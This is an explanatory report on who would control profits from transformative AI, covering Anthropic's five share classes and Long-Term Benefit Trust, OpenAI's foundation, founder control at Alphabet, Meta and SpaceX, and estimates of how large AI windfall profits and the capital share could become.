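# Wealth from transformative AI: how concentrated it could become and who would control it

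## AI profits, share ownership and votes at the leading companies

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for instance by doing most paid work. Several companies are trying to build it, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. If any of them succeeds, its profits could exceed those of any private firm so far, which raises the question of who would decide what happens to the money.

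Under company law, directors decide what a company does with its profit, and whoever elects the directors can replace them. At the leading AI companies, founders or trustees who own less than half of the company, or none of it, often have the power to elect directors.

### Profit, market value and the two halves of a share

Profit is a company's revenue minus its costs. Market value is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. It depends on what investors expect the company to earn in later years, so a company can be worth a great deal before it has made any profit.

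Revenue, profit, cash flow and market value differ widely at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.29 billion and a net loss of $80.75 billion for the first six months of 2026. About $72.4 billion of that loss was an accounting charge. Anthropic owed investors notes whose value rose with its stock, and it had to record the increase as an expense although no money left the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post on the company's stock market filing, puts cash flow for the same half-year at positive $3.9 billion. In November, investors bought shares at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026).

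A share in a company normally gives its owner economic rights and voting rights. Economic rights are a claim on profits, including part of any dividend and part of whatever is left if somebody buys the company or it closes down. Voting rights are a say in company decisions, chiefly the election of directors. In the simplest arrangement, each share carries one vote, so owning more shares increases both rights in proportion. A company's charter can separate these rights by creating shares with ten votes, shares with no vote, or shares with votes but no claim on money.

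Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are also public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, lists three things its directors must balance: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law sets no formula for the balance and lets only shareholders with a large enough holding sue over a failure to strike it. Members of the public therefore cannot enforce the duty, even though it covers their interests. In practice, the status gives directors legal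 protection to spend money on something other than returns, but leaves that choice to them.

### Where a profit can go

If an AI company earns $100 billion in a year before tax, it owes $21 billion at the US federal rate of 21%, ignoring deductions, and keeps $79 billion. Legislators set that rate, and holding votes in the company gives no formal say in it.

The directors then decide how to use the rest. They can reinvest it, which for an AI company mostly means buying chips and building data centers. Shareholders receive no cash from reinvestment, but if the projects work, the company becomes more valuable and its share price rises. Shareholders can then collect the gain by selling shares or borrowing against them. The directors can also pay a dividend, which is a sum of cash for each share, or order a buyback, in which the company buys its own shares from holders who want to sell. A buyback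 reduces the number of shares, so each remaining share represents a slightly larger fraction of the company. Finally, the directors can give money or shares to a charity or a fund with a charitable purpose. Everyone with economic rights bears the cost of a gift in proportion to their holdings, including those who would have preferred a dividend.

Suppose the directors of this company reinvest $50 billion, pay out $20 billion in dividends and give away $9 billion. An investor with a tenth of the economic rights gets $2 billion in cash and a tenth of whatever the $50 billion eventually produces, and bears $0.9 billion of the cost of the gift. A body with votes but no economic rights gets nothing, but if it elects most of the directors, it has more influence than the investor over how the money is divided.

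Delaware law leaves dividends, buybacks and gifts to the board, so shareholders do not vote on how profits are split. They elect directors and vote on a few major matters, such as mergers and changes to the charter. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), describes how voters at Anthropic choose the board, the board supervises management, and executives and staff make the daily decisions. People at each level have some discretion. Managers draw up the budgets that directors approve, and a director who wants to use the money differently has to outvote colleagues who may know the business better.

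Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has told investors not to expect dividends. For now, its shareholders can profit only if the share price rises, and the board controls any surplus.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and priced its shares on November 18, a day before trading was due to begin (Anthropic, 2026). The filing describes five classes of common stock, only two of which carry economic rights.

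The public can buy Anthropic's Class A shares, each of which has one vote and a full claim on profits. However many Class A shares the company issues, their holders together can never have more than 49.9% of the general vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter."

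Class N has the same economic rights but no vote, except where the law requires one. Its holders are mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google, and their shares convert to Class A if sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic has also placed 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, in its Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), the contracts filed alongside Anthropic's prospectus cap Amazon's stake at 12% but let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Being able to withhold that much money gives Google influence that vote counts don't measure.

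Class F is a single share with no economic rights and 50.1% of the general vote. It belongs to the Founder LLC, which seven co-founders own: Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president and chair of the board), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often described as a co-founder, is not a member. A majority of the members decides how to use the vote, so any four of the seven can control it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority agrees, the Founder LLC must split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders. Class F disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

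Anthropic's seven founders keep their 50.1% of the general vote even if the company issues more stock or they give away most of their own. According to Lichtenberg, each owns about 240 million Class A shares and can part with 98% of them and still have a say over the controlling vote. Anthropic had roughly 18 billion shares at the offering price, so the seven together owned a little over 9% of it. If they all gave away the full 98%, they would keep about 0.2% of the economic rights and still cast 50.1% of the general vote. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would transfer a great deal of wealth without reducing their control under these rules.

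Two charities that own Anthropic shares have signed irrevocable proxies giving their votes to Dario Amodei, the chief executive. The charities keep the economic rights to the shares.

Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders. It carries no economic rights and a vote on only a few matters, and employees forfeit it if they leave for a competitor. In September, before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters summary of reporting by The Information, described a plan for the employee stock to break ties on certain corporate issues.

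### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The remaining class, Class T, also consists of one share. It belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The share has no economic rights and no expiry date. The Trust can use it only to elect and remove a majority of the board, currently four of the seven directors. The founders' votes normally decide the other three seats. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because a single holder, the Trust, can choose most of its directors. This status exempts it from some of the exchange's requirements on board independence.

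In late October 2026, the Trust had four trustees and one empty seat. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In its July notice of Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) says that the trustees own no equity and are independent of management and investors. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

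On paper, this power gives the Trust considerable influence over the company's money, because the directors it chooses are a majority of the board, which declares dividends and approves gifts. But the trustees themselves have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI notes from the filing, so they can act only by choosing directors, advising, and replacing directors who disappoint them. The directors owe their legal duties to the company and its stated purpose, and they do not take instructions from the Trust.

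Critics have objected to several parts of the arrangement, and until the filing they complained most about its secrecy. On October 22, Theo Francis of *The Wall Street Journal* called the Trust opaque and observed that a body able to fill the board and block important decisions operated under undisclosed rules (available in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, loops (2026), writing under a pseudonym on LessWrong in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, had asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might bind the Trust's choice of directors. Anthropic met much of this complaint on October 26 by filing trust and founder agreements as exhibits, but the Trust had by then existed for three years.

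The trustees' independence is harder to establish from a document. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and those trustees and their successors have chosen the rest. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, calls relying on five people in this way "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He acknowledges that the founders' role in the selection could just as easily preserve the mission as weaken the oversight. Trustees hold no shares so that they don't benefit from a higher share price, but they also lose nothing by going along with management, and no outside group can vote them out for it.

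Mowshowitz, by contrast, worries that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds partly support this, since none of the four became known for AI research. That may matter less for decisions about money, because a central banker and the head of a global health charity are reasonable people to ask about how to use a very large surplus.

Vacancies are a more mundane problem, but possibly a more serious one. According to loops, Jay Kreps resigned from one of the Trust's four board seats in May 2026, and the Trust had still not filled it in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three chosen by shareholders (the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi), with the chief executive breaking ties under the charter then in force. The Trust therefore went at least four months without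 the board majority it was entitled to.

### Who can overrule the Trust

Before the offering, nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation allowed shareholders to override the Trust. In the certificate, loops found one way to convert Class T into ordinary stock, and it required the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several share classes. Any way around the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. When it announced the Trust in 2023, Anthropic had hinted that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

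The 2026 share classes changed who could assemble such a coalition.

1. Public shareholders cannot do it. They have no vote on the Trust's directors, and with at most 49.9% of the general vote they cannot carry a general resolution against the founders either.
2. The founders cannot do it by themselves. Their Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and on the other directors, but the seats that belong to Class T lie outside that vote.
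3. The founders and the employees together can. Mowshowitz lists this among his main findings from the filing: the founders will largely run Anthropic through Class F, and "with the employees they can overrule" the Trust.

The employees presumably exercise their part through Class E, which carries no financial rights and exists only for a few reserved votes. If the founders' part follows the ordinary rule for Class F, four of the seven founders can commit it.

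The founders would not call a vote to strip the Trust of its powers if they expected to lose it, so the check on them is strong only as long as employees might side with the trustees. There is reason to doubt they would, because they work for the founders and own stock whose price depends on the company's success, and anyone who quits in protest to join a rival loses the Class E vote. In the nearest precedent, OpenAI's employees revolted in 2023 in support of the chief executive their board had just fired, and management prevailed. But Anthropic recruited many people on the strength of its stated mission, and an open attempt to strip the Trust of its powers would force each of them to take a position.

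The Trust cannot overrule the founders on a merger or a change to the charter, because its Class T stock gives it no vote on either. But Delaware law requires the board to approve such a step before shareholders vote on it, so directors whom the Trust elected could block a sale of the company at the board stage, and the founders could block it in the shareholder vote.

The arrangement favors the trustees in the long run, because Class F lapses when too few founders remain, while Class T has no end date. Once Class F lapses, the Trust would still elect four directors, and the Class A holders, with no controlling bloc among them, would elect the other three. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point on. The seven founders could delay the lapse for decades, and the profits that would raise the question of control may well arrive before then.

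### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI separates votes from money through a simpler structure. In October 2025 it turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation has an economic stake of about 26%, but its special voting rights let it appoint and remove every one of the company's directors. A memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general records that power.

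The OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company is separate from its power over the board. If OpenAI issues new shares to raise money, the Foundation's 26% shrinks along with everyone else's percentage, but its power over the board does not change. Microsoft came out of the 2025 restructuring with about 27%, slightly more than the Foundation, but it has no right to appoint directors. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, so its share of the profits could grow if those profits become enormous.

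Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation has both the votes and a large economic stake. Higher profits at OpenAI add to the Foundation's charitable wealth, which gives its directors a legitimate reason to want the company to earn more but makes them less detached as overseers. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the charitable mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. She also pointed out that many of the Foundation's directors sit on the commercial board too, and that for people in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

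The overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's appointment power because people seldom remove themselves. Two exceptions reduce the overlap slightly. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote. Kolter's committee can require OpenAI to halt the release of a model, but its powers concern safety and give it no say over dividends or gifts. On those matters, the directors who run the company are largely the same people who are supposed to represent the charity.

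Outsiders have little way to check how the directors handle that double role. Aprill complains that companies like OpenAI have to publish very little about how they govern themselves. Anthropic's listing will require it to report regularly to its shareholders, including those with too few votes to outvote the others.

### SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta

The founders of the other three companies control them through dual-class stock, which gives the founders' shares many more votes than everyone else's. None of the three has a trust or foundation above its board.

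Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten and are not publicly traded, and Class C shares carry none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares. Both are directors, though neither is chief executive. Their combined stake in the company's profits is probably a little over a tenth, but they cast slightly more than half of the votes, so together they can outvote all other shareholders.

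Meta's share structure concentrates power in one person, Mark Zuckerberg, who is chief executive and chairs the board. As of 2025 he owned about 13% of the company but controlled about 61% of the votes, through shares that carry ten votes each. Outside investors' proposals to move to one vote per share regularly fail because Zuckerberg votes against them.

Elon Musk had an even larger share of both the equity and the votes at SpaceX. Before the company absorbed xAI in February 2026, he owned about 42% of the equity and controlled about 79% of the votes. The shares SpaceX issued in the merger will have changed both figures. Musk's position is the closest of the three to ordinary ownership, because one person has both the largest claim on the profits and the power to direct them.

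Ten-vote shares normally turn into one-vote shares when the founder sells them or gives them away, so a founder who wants to donate a fortune has to give up control too. In 2016 Facebook, now Meta, proposed a new class of non-voting stock that would have let Zuckerberg fund his philanthropy without losing his voting majority. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before trial. Anthropic reached a similar result with Class F, which puts the votes into one share regardless of how much stock the founders own, and it did so before the public had bought any of its stock.

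Investors dislike unequal voting rights in principle but keep buying the shares. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock. Across all industries the proportion was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Ritter also found that technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence that founder control improves performance, because only founders whose companies investors badly want to own can insist on keeping the votes. The same gap would therefore appear even if control made no difference. Judging by these figures, though, investors will not stop founders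 from keeping control, at least while the business is doing well.

### Economic stakes and votes compared

The table shows each main holder's claim on profits and its power over the company. The figures for Anthropic date from its 2026 filing and offering, Microsoft's from October 2025, and those for Meta and SpaceX from before the xAI merger. The founders' percentage at Anthropic is calculated from the number of shares.

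| Company | Holder | Economic stake | Voting control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | A little over 9% | 50.1% of general votes through Class F, plus the votes of their own Class A shares; normally decide three of seven directors |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes four of seven directors; no general vote |
| Anthropic | All Class A holders, including the founders | Full claim on profits for each share | At most 49.9% of general votes |
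| Anthropic | Amazon, Google and other Class N partners | Full claim on profits for each share; Amazon's stake capped at 12% | None, except where the law requires it |
| Anthropic | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About 5% | None, except where the law requires it |
| Anthropic | Employees, through Class E | None from this class | Limited matters only; with the founders, can overrule the Trust |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | About 26% | Appoints and removes every director |
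| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 27% | Appoints no directors |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 42% | About 79% of votes |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Probably a little over a tenth | Slightly more than half of votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% | About 61% of votes |

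## How large the profits could be and who would capture them

The OpenAI Foundation's 26% and the Anthropic founders' 9% are claims on profits that mostly do not exist yet. Some people expect those profits to become the largest transfer of wealth in history. Smith (2026) similarly predicts in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* that AI could be the greatest "wealth creation event" in American history, ahead of the railroads, if the US economy grows well and AI becomes a larger part of it. Smith, an economist and blogger who bought Anthropic shares on their first day of trading, is predicting the creation of wealth rather than its transfer, and only in the US.

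### New wealth, transferred wealth and market value

Suppose a firm replaces a support agent paid $50,000 a year with an AI service that costs $20,000. If the service answers the same calls, the economy at first produces nothing extra, and the agent's $50,000 is transferred to others. The AI company gains $20,000 in revenue, and the firm saves $30,000, which competition may force it to pass on to customers. New wealth appears if the agent finds other useful work, or if the service answers calls that nobody answered before.

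*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) brings together studies showing that AI can both create new output and reduce workers' income. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents and found that AI assistance raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15%. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers in the occupations most exposed to text and image generators got fewer jobs and earned less after those tools were released.

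Market value is measured at one moment and profit over a year, which complicates comparisons between them. People who study this question usually call a firm's profits windfall profits once they exceed 1% of gross world product, the total yearly output of all countries. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026, so the threshold is about $1.26 trillion a year. Anthropic's market value already exceeds that figure, but its yearly profit is far below it.

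### Three earlier shifts of wealth

The oil price rises of the 1970s were close to a pure transfer, since importers paid far more for roughly the same oil. Exporting countries' petroleum earnings rose from about $23 billion in 1972 to about $140 billion in 1977, according to Daniel Yergin's history *The Prize*. World output in 1977 was around $7.3 trillion, so the extra $117 billion was about 1.6% of it. Importers paid roughly that much extra each year while prices stayed high.

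Russian privatization transferred a stock of existing assets from the state to private owners. In *From Soviets to Oligarchs* (2018), Filip Novokmet, Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the Russian state's net wealth fell from about three years of national income in 1990 to less than one in 2015, while private wealth rose from about one year of national income to three and a half. Russia produced roughly 2% of world output, so assets worth two years of its income equal about 4% of one year's world output. Tenants received a large part of this wealth because the state gave them their apartments. The oil and metals companies that made a few businessmen famous were a smaller part of the total, but they gave their owners far more power.

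The largest and most ordinary of the three is the wealth Americans pass on to heirs and charities. Cerulli Associates, a research firm that serves fund managers, projected in 2024 that this would total $124 trillion by 2048, with $105 trillion going to heirs and $18 trillion to charities. That is about $5 trillion a year over 25 years.

| Shift of wealth | Stock or yearly flow | Approximate size as a share of one year's world output |
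| --- | --- | --- |
| Oil price rises, 1972 to 1977 | Flow | 1.6% |
| Russian privatization, 1990 to 2015 | Stock | 4% |
| Expected US inheritance and bequests to 2048 | Flow | 4% |
| One AI company at the windfall threshold | Flow | 1% |
| SpaceX and Anthropic at their 2026 offering prices | Stock | 2.6% |

Relative to the world economy, a single company at the threshold would therefore collect less each year than the oil exporters did. Its profits would be about a quarter of what Americans are likely to inherit annually. AI profits would exceed those inheritances only if the whole industry earned more than $5 trillion a year, which is possible if AI becomes transformative. Workers receive a little over half of the world's income, or about $66 trillion at 2026 output. If AI did the work that earns half of that sum, and its suppliers kept as profit 15% of the wages formerly paid for it, they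 would earn about $5 trillion a year.

The claim is plausible if AI does much of the paid work and its suppliers keep a good part of the savings. The "in history" part is harder to defend, because nobody has comparable accounts for conquest, slavery or colonial rule.

### What the 2026 share offerings were worth

SpaceX and Anthropic both went public in 2026, at valuations of $1.77 trillion and $1.5 trillion respectively. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, a record at the time, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX IPO raises US$75 billion in biggest debut of all time* (2026). SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so only part of its value reflects expectations about AI.

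Anthropic (2026) passed that record in November. It and a few existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion. Seven chip and cloud companies or their affiliates (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock. Almost all the money went to the company, and existing shareholders received only about $2 billion of the total. The founders and staff became rich on paper, through the shares they still held.

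Reports of Anthropic's value after listing vary by more than $600 billion. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives $2.01 trillion at the opening price of $111.50 and about $1.75 trillion at the first day's close of $97.17. Kommersant's *После IPO Anthropic занял седьмое место среди самых дорогих компаний мира* (2026) gives $1.8 trillion at the same close and ranks Anthropic as the world's seventh most valuable company. Smith says the value fell to $1.175 trillion the next day, which would put Anthropic fourteenth.

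Smith's lower figure, $1.175 trillion, cannot use the same share count as the others. The $1.5 trillion valuation is fully diluted, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), so it includes shares the company has promised to staff but not yet issued. On that count of roughly 18 billion shares, $1.175 trillion would imply a share price of $65, but the stock had not fallen below $83 by November 23, according to Fore's *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.* (2026). The price that day was around $88, which makes Anthropic worth about $1.6 trillion. Elsewhere in the same post, Smith gives nearly the same fully diluted value, about 80% of $2 trillion. The $1.175 trillion figure probably leaves out unissued shares, and $1.6 trillion is the better measure of what all the claims on the company were worth.

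Smith quotes Andrew Benson's breakdown of the ownership. Benson assumed a value of $2 trillion, and the table scales his amounts down to match a value of $1.6 trillion.

| Holder | Approximate share | Value at $1.6 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven controlling co-founders | 10% | $159 billion |
| Benjamin Mann, if his stake equals each of theirs | 1.4% | $22 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% | $80 billion |
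| Employees' options and stock | 17% | $265 billion |
| Everyone else, mainly outside investors | 67% | $1,074 billion |

Most of the gain belongs to investors, including companies such as Google and Amazon that have many shareholders of their own. The founders and about 5,300 employees hold a little over a quarter. Fore gives a lower estimate of these two groups' combined wealth, with $433 billion at the first close and about $350 billion at a share price of $88. The fall in the share price alone would have reduced the $433 billion only to about $390 billion. All of these figures are estimates before tax.

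The gains were also uneven among employees. The average gain was more than $44 million at the offering price. Fore cites an estimate by the investment firm Hill that 598 employees other than the founders had at least $100 million each. Benson calculates that at a $2 trillion valuation, the roughly 3,000 people hired in 2026 would have had $10 million to $20 million each, compared with $200 million to $300 million for those hired in 2024.

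OpenAI has not yet listed, but in October 2025 more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of its stock. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to Tech Brew, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI's latest target valuation is $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier figure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

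### Seven doublings from the windfall threshold

Present profits are far below 1% of gross world product, as Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 show. Preliminary figures, which Mowshowitz discussed in October, put revenue at $16.8 billion and the adjusted operating margin at 11%. The amended filing of November 2 raised both figures. Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026) lists revenue of $16.956 billion and adjusted operating profit of $2.463 billion, a margin of about 15%.

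1. Four quarters like that one would bring in $67.8 billion of revenue and $9.85 billion of adjusted operating profit.
2. One percent of the IMF's figure for world output is $1,263 billion.
3. The second number is 128 times the adjusted profit, and 128 is 2 multiplied by itself seven times. Anthropic's profit would have to double seven times.

The preliminary figures would have given about 7.4 doublings. The IMF's dollar total dates from April, but Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports that the IMF's October growth forecast was 3.1%, the same as in April, so the threshold has probably not moved much. It does rise over time, and the IMF expects world output of $158 trillion in 2031, which would add another third of a doubling.

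How long seven doublings would take depends on which trend continues. Revenue grew by about 47% between the second and third quarters. If profit grew at that pace, it would double every five and a half months and reach the threshold in a little over three years. But adjusted profit grew by only 10% in the quarter, and at that rate seven doublings would take about twelve and a half years. Neither calculation is a forecast. At a 15% margin, a company earning $1.26 trillion would need revenue of about $8.4 trillion, or 7% of world output. Even at a 40% margin, it would need more than $3 trillion.

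The adjusted figure leaves out stock-based pay and a charge of nearly $2 billion for matching employees' charitable donations. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that, with those costs included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, which would remain a loss however many times it doubled.

The threshold of 1% of world output is well above any past company's yearly profit. Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, made about $161 billion in 2022, one of the largest yearly profits any company had reported, and that was 0.16% of world output.

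### What a $1.5 trillion price implies

The price-to-earnings ratio is a company's market value divided by its yearly profit, and large, established companies often trade at ratios between 15 and 30. At those ratios, a company worth $1.5 trillion would earn between $50 billion and $100 billion a year. Anthropic's adjusted net profit, annualized from the third quarter, is about $12.7 billion, so investors who valued it at $1.5 trillion paid about 118 times earnings, evidently because they expect its profits to multiply.

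Investors have to wait for those profits, with no dividends in the meantime. If they want a return of 10% a year, the company must be worth about $3.9 trillion in ten years. If it is then valued at 20 times its yearly profit, that profit must be $195 billion. This would exceed Aramco's 2022 profit in dollars, but would probably be only about 0.1% of world output by then.

A company that earned $1.26 trillion a year would be worth about $25 trillion at the same ratio of value to earnings, five times as much as Apple in November 2026 and 17 times Anthropic's offering value. If investors want a return of 10% a year, that offering value of $1.5 trillion implies at most a 15% chance that Anthropic will be worth $25 trillion in ten years, and less if more moderate success is worth anything. Smith, who calls himself very bullish, talks about Anthropic becoming as valuable as Google or Microsoft,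 which would a little more than double his money.

The 2026 valuations are therefore evidence that investors expect a very profitable company, but weak evidence that they expect windfall profits. Investors may be wrong. They may also think that a company so rich would face new taxes or have to issue many more shares, in which case they would pay less for it even if they considered windfall profits likely.

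### Whether the owners of capital would take most of the income

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, makes the broader argument that AI could push the capital share close to 100%. The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers, and in rich countries it has long stayed within a fairly narrow range.

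Their case turns on how easily capital can replace labor. In a standard model of production, the ratio of capital income to labor income depends on how much capital there is per worker:

capital income ÷ labor income = A × (K ÷ L)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labor, and A is a constant. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily capital and labor can replace each other. When σ is below 1, they mostly have to be used together, so adding machines makes workers scarcer relative to machines, wages rise, and capital's share of income falls. When σ is above 1, the extra machines do workers' jobs and capital's share rises.

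If capital receives 40% of an economy's income, the effect of a tenfold increase in capital per worker depends on σ, which measures how easily capital can replace labor. Capital's share would fall to about 13% if σ is 0.6, but rise to 68% if σ is 2. With σ at 2, a hundredfold increase would raise it to 87%. Most estimates from past data put σ below 1, which is one reason many economists rejected Thomas Piketty's 2013 warning that wealth would become increasingly concentrated. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but is likely to be right about a future in which AI and robots can do any job. Wages would then no longer distribute income widely, and wealth would compound fastest for those with the most to invest. Without redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest when the change came, or to their heirs.

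The past estimates do not refute this, since no earlier machine could do every job, but they show how much the argument depends on AI being a near-complete substitute for human workers. If even a few valuable tasks still require people, those tasks become the bottleneck, and wages for them can rise very high. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in a related reply, *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), that people will keep wanting things from other people and that this demand will create work. This is plausible for teachers, performers and priests, but Thompson doesn't settle whether it could support the wages of several billion workers.

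Trammell and Patel also worry that the best returns go to owners of private companies, whose shares ordinary savers cannot buy. The listings of SpaceX and Anthropic have weakened that point a little, since anybody with a brokerage account can now buy shares in both. But private investors had already valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so the public could invest only after the company had gained about a trillion dollars in value.

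A high capital share would not by itself bring windfall profits to AI companies, because capital includes land, power stations, chips and data centers as well as shares in Anthropic. Competition could hold AI developers to an ordinary return while workers still lost most of their income to the owners of other capital. In that case, Trammell and Patel could be right about inequality, but a rule that applied only to windfall profits would raise no money.

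### Whether one company could keep its rivals out

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two, usually because it costs a lot to start and little to serve each additional customer. Water supply is the usual example, and AI looks similar in some ways. If it costs $10 billion to train a model and $1 to serve each unit of use, a single company selling 10 billion units has an average cost of $2 per unit. If two companies each train an equally good model and split those sales evenly, their average cost is $3 per unit.

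The same example shows why high fixed costs do not guarantee high profits. Once both companies have spent their $10 billion, each will cut its price to gain customers as long as the price stays above $1. If customers see no difference between the models, neither company recovers what it spent on training. A company in this position earns a large profit only if its competitors give up or its product is clearly better.

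Marciniak argues that large companies have advantages beyond training models. A company with its own cloud platform and millions of customers can reserve scarce chips, spread its costs over many services and build its model into software that people already use. Smaller firms can invent new applications, but they rent the infrastructure from the same few suppliers. Marciniak also cites a study by Babina and colleagues in which US firms that invested more in AI grew faster, with the gains concentrated among already large firms.

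That advantage belongs to a handful of large companies rather than to one. In *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib reject the stronger view that AI is a natural monopoly, and the 2026 market mostly supports their view. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks in October (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*), and Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and open-source models. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, limit what the leading companies can charge for work that a slightly weaker model does well enough. Marciniak lists open-weight models, rented cloud capacity and the falling cost of running models among the things that keep the market open to newcomers.

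Competition has already cost Anthropic money. According to Nolan, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15% over the same period, mostly because the company bought expensive computing capacity at short notice. Revenue still rose by more than $5 billion, so customers were clearly willing to buy much more at the new prices.

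Companies that supply computing could also capture some of the profits. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue. By the end of September it had committed to spend a further $895.4 billion, 13 times its annualized revenue. Deutscher reports that leases with Google and Broadcom make up nearly a third of this, and that Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX each have computing deals with Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Google and SpaceX earn money as suppliers if Claude succeeds, but they also develop Gemini and Grok, so they would still earn money if those models took Claude's customers.

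Customers could gain more than any of these companies. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices. If AI companies kept the same share, they would have to create value equal to 45% of world output before their combined profits reached 1% of it. The 2.2% figure is an average across all kinds of innovation, and AI companies may well keep more, as some software companies have. Still, the estimate suggests that AI could be enormously valuable to the world without making its developers as rich as the windfall threshold implies.

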